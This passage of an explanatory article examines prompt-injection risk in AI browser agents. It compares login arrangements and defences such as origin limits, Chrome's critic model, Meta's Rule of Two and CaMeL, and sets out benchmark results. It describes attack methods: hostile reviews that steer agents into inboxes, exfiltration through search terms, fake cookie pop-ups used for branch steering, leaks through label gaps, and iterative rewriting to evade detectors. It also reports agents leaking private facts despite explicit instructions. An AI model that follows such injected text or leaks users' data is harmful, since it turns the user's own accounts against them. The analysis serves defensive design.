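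But the user is approving a login here, and once it succeeds the agent can generally do whatever the account allows. OpenAI's sign-in form has the same limitation. A credential for a single task would be much narrower. It might permit one booking on a particular flight, up to a set price, and then expire. This would resemble the capabilities Hardy proposed after the Tymshare incident, because the same object would identify the action and grant permission for it. The airline would have to support such credentials, since a password manager can only supply a login that the site already accepts.

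### Booking a flight from an emailed itinerary

Suppose a conference organiser emails a speaker an itinerary with a flight number, dates and a hotel, and the speaker wants an agent to book the flight. The agent may come across an attacker's text in another email, in a review on a fare comparison site, or in the itinerary itself if an impostor sent it.

The table compares an agent in the speaker's own browser, an agent with no logins, and an agent logged in only to the airline. It covers the case where an injection gets past the model and no permission prompt stops it.

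| | Full session | No session | Airline login only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Useful steps** | | | |
| Find the itinerary in the inbox | Yes | No, the user copies it | No, the user copies it |
| Compare public fares | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Book with saved passenger and card details | Yes | No | Yes |
| Add the trip to an online calendar | Yes | No | No |
| **Attacks** | | | |
| Give false fares or a link to a fake airline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
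| Leak the travel dates and hotel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel other trips or copy a passport number from the airline account | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read email and steal login codes | Yes | No | No |
| Act in bank or work accounts | Yes | No | No |

With a full logged-in session, the agent can book the flight after the speaker types one sentence. But a single review on the fare site containing malicious instructions could make the agent search the speaker's inbox for a login code unrelated to the flight.

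If the agent has no logged-in session, the speaker pastes the itinerary into the chat, lets the agent find a fare and then books it themselves. The most serious remaining danger is probably the fake airline site, because the speaker would type a card number into it. A thief might also want to know when the speaker will be away from home.

With only the airline login, the agent can complete the purchase, and any damage stays mostly within the airline account. By default, the cloud browser asks the speaker to confirm the booking, so the speaker could notice a wrong flight. It also prompts the speaker about new websites, which would interrupt an attempt to send the passport number to an unfamiliar site. That second prompt would not appear if the attacker controlled the fare site, because the speaker had already allowed it.

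The speaker can reduce the danger further by comparing fares and using the airline account in separate conversations. The agent first compares fares while it has no logins. The speaker then starts a new conversation, types in the chosen flight and logs the agent in to the airline. The fare site's text never enters the conversation that can use the account, and typing the flight number instead of pasting the itinerary keeps out any instructions hidden in it. This preserves most of the useful steps and adds a few minutes. Vendors could build this sequence into the agent, since no product should rely on users to work it out.

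### Logins that bring the danger back

The airline login works fairly well because an airline account contains little text from strangers. The speaker may well prefer to log the agent in to email, since the itinerary is already there. But that one login restores much of the danger of a full session, because anyone can write to the inbox and it receives login codes and password resets for other accounts.

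Separating sites also cannot help when the private data and the attacker's text are on the same site. In the Instagram attack by Trail of Bits, the agent could have sent the data through Instagram's own chat, so confining it to Instagram would not have been enough. Slack, LinkedIn and GitHub similarly display strangers' messages.

Isolated browsers also collect logins over time. Brave keeps the agent's profile, including its logins, after the user closes the window, and OpenAI's cloud browser keeps its logins too. A user who logs the agent in to an airline one month, a utility company the next and an email account after that ends up with a second session logged in to all three. OpenAI lets users clear the cookies for one site or for all of them. A vendor could clear them automatically after every task, but users would then have to log in more often.

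Private facts can also stay in the agent's conversation after it leaves the site where it found them. In *AgentTell*, agents that had learned something private on one site revealed it through their actions on another in 61.1 per cent of sessions, despite explicit instructions not to disclose it. A fact was more likely to leak if the agent had used it in an earlier task. Separate cookies do not prevent these leaks, but starting a new conversation for each task should help, provided that the agent's long-term memory does not carry the same facts across.

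### Organisations that block AI browsers

Some organisations avoid these choices by blocking AI browsers altogether. The research firm Gartner advised companies to do so in its December 2025 report *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* quotes Gartner's analysts as writing that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future".

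Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that Gartner's analysts objected to default settings that put user experience ahead of security, and warned of prompt injection, stolen credentials and expensive mistakes in corporate purchasing. They also predicted that employees would have the browser complete their compulsory security training. Some of these risks don't involve an attacker, so better separation would not remove them.

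It is unclear how many organisations followed this advice. Rebholz told Hurley that some were refusing AI browsers or "veering towards the path of not allowing it", but he gave no count. Companies that did not want a full ban could switch off Agent Mode in the enterprise version of Atlas and keep the rest of the browser.

Banning AI browsers on company computers does not stop an employee from opening work email in one at home. Rebholz therefore wants companies to allow access to sensitive services, such as email, Slack and Teams, only from approved and monitored company devices. This is similar to Microsoft's rule that privileged servers should refuse connections from ordinary workstations, but it applies to all staff.

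Blocking has also become harder because the agent no longer has to come as a separate browser. A company that banned Atlas by name now has to consider ChatGPT's desktop app, its cloud browser and an extension for Chrome. Websites can refuse the cloud browser, so a company could keep it out of its internal sites. The extension works through the employee's own browser and logins, so the company would have to control which extensions its staff can install.

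## Limiting what an agent may do after reading untrusted content

Separate logins do not help when a task requires the agent to read a stranger's text and then use the user's account. For such tasks, designers can assume that the agent has read something hostile and restrict what it may do next.

A small purchase illustrates the drawbacks of each restriction. Suppose a user asks an agent to check the price of a kettle at two online shops and buy it from the cheaper one. Both shops publish customer reviews, so both pages contain untrusted content. To make the purchase, the agent needs the user's saved address and card.

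### The same-origin policy extended to agents

Trail of Bits recommends a rule that counts origins. The agent's software keeps a list for each conversation and adds the origin of every page that a tool loads. Each attached file counts as a separate origin. The list determines which requests the agent may make:

| Origins in the conversation | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
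| One | Only to that origin |
| Two or more | None |

The rule blocks everything in the last case because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

This limit would have stopped the Gmail thefts from Comet. The attacker's page would have been the only origin on the list, so the agent could not have contacted Gmail. The software would also have to check redirects, since one of the exploits used a redirect.

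The kettle purchase fails too, because once the agent has opened the first shop's site, it may contact only that shop, so it cannot look at the second. If the user attaches both product pages to the chat, the agent can compare the prices but cannot place the order. The user would need one conversation for each shop and a third for the purchase, and would have to copy the prices between them. The purchase might still fail at the checkout, because many shops send buyers to another company's site to pay.

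Web search is just as awkward, because after one search the agent could not open any of the results. Trail of Bits treats search as a tool with several origins, which the agent may use only while the list is empty. The firm is this strict because it had smuggled private data out through Google Search by combining the data with rare search terms, which a site owner can monitor in Google's Search Console.

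Trail of Bits says the approach is flexible and efficient if designed well. That may be true for tasks on a single site, but it is hard to see how it could be for shopping or planning a trip.

The rule also leaves some attacks possible. Text that the user typed into the chat has no origin, so a hostile page can still receive it if that page is the only entry on the list. The agent has the most freedom when the list is empty, which is safe only if the user wrote the request. With LayerX's CometJacking links, an attacker writes it.

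### Chrome's origin sets and checking model

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for agents that use several sites in one task. Each session has two sets of origins. The agent may read pages from both sets, but may click and type only on pages from the second. If both shops were in the second set, the agent could compare the kettles and order one in a single conversation. The browser withholds frames from any other origin, so unrelated advertisements on the shops' pages would never reach the model.

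The main model, called the planner, proposes each new origin. A "gating function" that receives no untrusted web content then decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. Chrome also checks the actions the planner chooses. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a description of the action without the page's text and judges whether it serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects the action, the planner gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

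An injected review that told the agent to open Gmail would therefore have to get past the critic, which had never read the review. The critic is less useful against an instruction that fits the task. If a review convinces the planner that the more expensive kettle is the cheaper one, the critic receives an order for a kettle from one of the two shops, which is what the user asked for. Parker writes that the critic cannot be poisoned "directly from the web", but web content can still influence it indirectly, because the planner has read the web and proposes the actions that the critic judges.

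The browser can enforce the two sets in ordinary code, but a model helps decide what goes into them. Trail of Bits' rule doesn't depend on a model's judgement, and Google has traded that certainty for an agent that can finish more tasks. Chrome does have some fixed checks, including one that allows a web address written by the model only if it is known and public. This check targets the last step in most of the thefts from Comet.

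Google first released a simpler version that tracked only the second set. Some weeks later, in tests by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, Gemini could still read the frame. The full design might also have allowed Gemini to read it, because the frame was relevant to the question they had asked. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) again describes the critic and the limit on sites but does not mention a separate read-only set.

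### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts the agent's combination of powers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. Willison's lethal trifecta partly inspired Meta's version, which is broader because C includes changing things as well as sending data out.

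Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders. Removing B means running the assistant without real data, so it couldn't handle a user's actual inbox. The developer can remove C by letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft.

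To buy the kettle, the agent reads reviews, uses the saved card and places an order. This needs all three properties, so the rule requires supervision. Similarly, Meta's travel assistant must ask the user before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit, and it may not open addresses it has constructed itself.

An agent can also move from one pair of properties to another. In Meta's example, it starts on the open internet, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. Any hostile instructions it picked up remain in the conversation, but they can no longer make it send data out. Meta's definition of C also includes changing systems, so the agent should lose that ability too. Otherwise, an instruction from the web could still make it delete internal records.

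Developers can apply the rule before writing any code, but they learn from it only that a safeguard is necessary. For many of the most useful tasks, that safeguard is a person who has to click "approve".

### The exchange between Willison and Brave

After Brave published its Reddit attack on Comet in August 2025, its privacy lead defended the company's proposed remedies in a public online discussion. The lead said training the model was necessary but not sufficient, and that browsers also needed guarantees, such as a way to distinguish web content from the user's instructions. Willison, who had seen no credible technique for this, asked how Brave planned to do it.

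The privacy lead agreed that nobody could separate the user's words from untrusted text once both were inside the model, and said Brave had meant separating them earlier, while the browser could still identify the user's words. Brave was exploring a design in which one model reads both and proposes a plan, and a second model that never receives the untrusted text evaluates the plan.

Willison replied that knowing the source does not solve the problem of passing untrusted text through a model without letting it trigger actions. He said CaMeL, a research design, was the most credible pattern he had seen, and he wanted to see a browser agent that implemented it robustly. The lead answered that Brave was looking into CaMeL but that it was challenging to implement.

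By the end they agreed that the separation has to happen outside the model, but they still favoured different planners. In Brave's proposal, as in the Chrome design Google described that December, the planner has read the hostile page and another model checks its work, whereas CaMeL's planner never reads the page.

### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

CaMeL develops the dual-model (or dual-LLM) pattern, which Willison published in 2023. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) summarises the pattern as a privileged model that plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted data but has no tools and can only return values.

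The values can still be false. If the user wants to send a file to an address mentioned in an email, a hostile email can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The privileged model's plan then sends the file there.

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", comes from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. It deals with this weakness by attaching labels to data. With suitable tools, it would buy the kettle like this:

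1. The planner receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches both product pages, extracts a price from each, compares the prices and orders from the cheaper shop.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the first page and asks the quarantined model for the price. The model returns a number.
3. The interpreter labels the number with its source and with who may receive it. The labels pass on to anything the program computes from the number.
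4. The interpreter repeats this for the second shop and compares the two prices.
5. Before it places the order, the interpreter checks the labels on everything the order contains against security policies. One policy might require the delivery address to come from the user, and another might allow the card details to go only to the chosen shop. If a check fails, the order does not go through.

A review that tells the agent to open the user's mailbox achieves nothing, because the program has no step that opens a mailbox. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent keeps to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The labels guard against an attacker who feeds bad data into a legitimate step. In an example from Trail of Bits, CaMeL blocks an attempt to email a confidential document because the document's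 label does not allow that recipient. Hardy's capabilities worked similarly, because the reference to a file carried the permission to use it.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo tests agents on simulated office and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. It measures completed tasks and successful attacks in the same runs. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL solves 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, which would be a modest drop.

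Garby and colleagues found a much higher one when they reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models:

| | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Successful attacks, policies off | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| Successful attacks, policies on | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

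The completion rates are rough because the researchers ran only 16 tasks, three times each. They also left out attacked runs that did not finish. They cite another team's test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, in which CaMeL completed only 7 of 21 with its policies on, so 77 per cent is probably not a reliable estimate for someone who wants the full protection.

Most of the attacks failed even without the policies, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never include. But the attacks came from a fixed set. A persistent attacker would look for combinations where the plan already includes the tool the attack needs, so switching the policies off to complete more tasks would be risky.

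A less drastic design may reduce task completion less. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's tool calls, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent in its developers' tests, while task completion fell only from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent.

Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, and used a proof checker to verify that its labels work as intended. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Randori can still complete more tasks than CaMeL because its planner can declare, before any untrusted data arrives, that a sensitive step may use a particular piece of it.

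Both successful attacks exploited such a declaration. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case in their tests and placed it outside their threat model. The labels show that the payment details came from the file, but they cannot establish whether the payment request is genuine.

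### What CaMeL leaves exposed

The kettle purchase has a milder version of this problem. A dishonest shop, or a review that confuses the quarantined model, can produce a false low price. The program then orders from the wrong shop, even though every label is correct.

The label tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a note only if the user's bank balance is below some amount. When CaMeL's interpreter changes the note, it marks the note as secret. When it skips the change, the note stays unmarked, even though anyone who sees the unchanged note can tell that the balance is at least that amount. The program can then send an email that depends on the note, and the policy does not block it. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that its labels do not cover. Each blocked attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough retries can reveal all of it.

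These gaps are probably harder to exploit than a plain injection, because an attacker who cannot write the program would need the planner to produce one with the right structure. They still weaken the claim of provable security. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose features make information flow hard to predict, and suggests a small language designed for the purpose.

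AI browsers are a larger obstacle. A policy can govern a tool that sends email because each call specifies a recipient and a message. Many agents instead click at a position on the screen, and the same click might close an advertisement or confirm a payment. The planner also has to write its program without seeing the page, so it must allow in advance for cookie banners, pop-ups and out-of-stock products.

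Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. The researchers report keeping up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the agent solved 28 per cent of the same 109 tasks.

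They also found an attack that works despite the fixed plan, which they call branch steering. Since most plans include a step for closing cookie pop-ups, an attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one. The quarantined model reports the advertisement as a cookie pop-up, the program follows the branch for closing it, and the click opens the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second model as a check, but both defences failed against some versions of the attack.

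Replanning after every step would make the agent more adaptable. FIDES, another dual-model design, does this while hiding the tools' results from the planner. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, FIDES used about 30 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with about twice as many for the CaMeL version.

### Asking the user to approve

Chrome's agent asks the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. Parker writes that it will also "try to" pause before purchases, messages and other consequential steps. These pauses are less certain than the check on sensitive sites, which uses a fixed list, because the software first has to recognise that a step is consequential.

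For the kettle, a good prompt would show the shop, item, price and delivery address, and the user could spot a wrong order in a few seconds. But the user would have to repeat the comparison to discover that a review had steered the agent away from the cheaper shop.

Asking the user to approve an action works best when its whole effect fits on the screen. The details shown should come from the browser or the shop rather than the model, because a model that has followed injected instructions may describe its action misleadingly.

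Trail of Bits suggests showing users the exact text the model is about to read, which would expose hidden passages. It concedes that few people would review a long document properly, and that the feature could become "security theater". Meta also cautions that users may blindly confirm a warning, and that requiring approval works poorly for background jobs.

With a design like CaMeL, the user could approve the whole plan once, before the agent reads any hostile text. Foerster and colleagues cite this as an advantage of explicit plans. But their plans averaged 213 lines of code, so most users would need a summary, and someone would have to check that it was accurate.

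### Classifiers and trained resistance

The remaining defences are meant to make the model follow injections less often. Chrome runs a classifier on every page the agent reads and blocks actions if the classifier flags the page as an attempt to manipulate the model. Anthropic uses similar "probes" on the data that tools return, and some of its products add a second classifier that can block dangerous actions. The tests of Perplexity's detector showed how a persistent attacker gets past such filters.

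Models themselves have become much harder to fool. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers. The testers collected 1,130 attacks that worked across several models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1 and 20.0 per cent.

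Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on this benchmark. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13 per cent against indirect injection. The companies used different tests, so their results do not show which model is more robust.

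For browser agents, The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios, a large improvement on the success rates researchers measured in 2025. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations users meet, this result would be compatible with up to about 2.3 per cent of situations being vulnerable, and attackers do not choose situations at random. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark based on long business tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, though PromptArmor sells AI security and has an interest in finding such attacks.

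Anthropic also tested its models as coding agents. An automated attacker, which had practised on the same 40 scenarios with earlier models, got 200 attempts at each scenario. These are the results with extended thinking switched on:

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
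| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

Opus 5 resisted more than 99 per cent of the attempts, but the attacker still succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. The probes helped Opus 5 a good deal but made little difference to Mythos 5, where the rise from 8 to 11 scenarios is probably due to chance.

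Anthropic fairly qualifies the table by noting that real attackers usually do not know the exact setting and risk detection if they try repeatedly. But an attacker can buy the same product and practice the attack on a private account first.

### A failure rate of 1 per cent

In an earlier test of the Claude for Chrome extension, Anthropic used an attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports an attack success rate of 1 per cent, which it describes as a meaningful risk.

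If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.99^100 = 1 − 0.366 = 0.634

If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 of them would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation is still a useful warning.

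Attacks fail every time in some scenarios and succeed repeatedly in others. With Opus 4.8, 7.03 per cent of attempts on the coding scenarios succeeded. If attempts were independent, 200 per scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke only 23. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking and no probes, 0.54 per cent of attempts succeeded. All of those successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, so about 7.6 per cent of attempts in that scenario must have worked. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for the older Claude Opus 4.6. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, whereas it would have been close to 100 per cent if attempts were independent.

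In these tests, assuming that attempts are independent overstates how many situations an attacker can break. The same assumption can also badly understate the danger, because an attacker who sees why one injection failed can improve the next. In the tests of Perplexity's detector, eight rounds of rewriting raised the success rate from 1.4 to 60.4 per cent, whereas independent attempts at the original rate would have reached only about 11 per cent.

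Attacks on different users are not independent either, because an injection that fools one user's agent will probably fool others that run the same model. An average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that each page has a small chance of fooling the agent, or that one page in a hundred fools it almost every time, in which case attackers would copy that page.

Different defences can fail on the same attack. If a classifier and a model each miss 1 per cent of attacks and their failures are independent, both will miss one attack in 10,000. But an attacker will search for text that fools both.

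Repeated attempts don't help an attacker get past a fixed limit on what an agent may do. If CaMeL's program has no step that opens the mailbox, an injection can't make the agent open it, no matter how well it is written or how many times the attacker tries.
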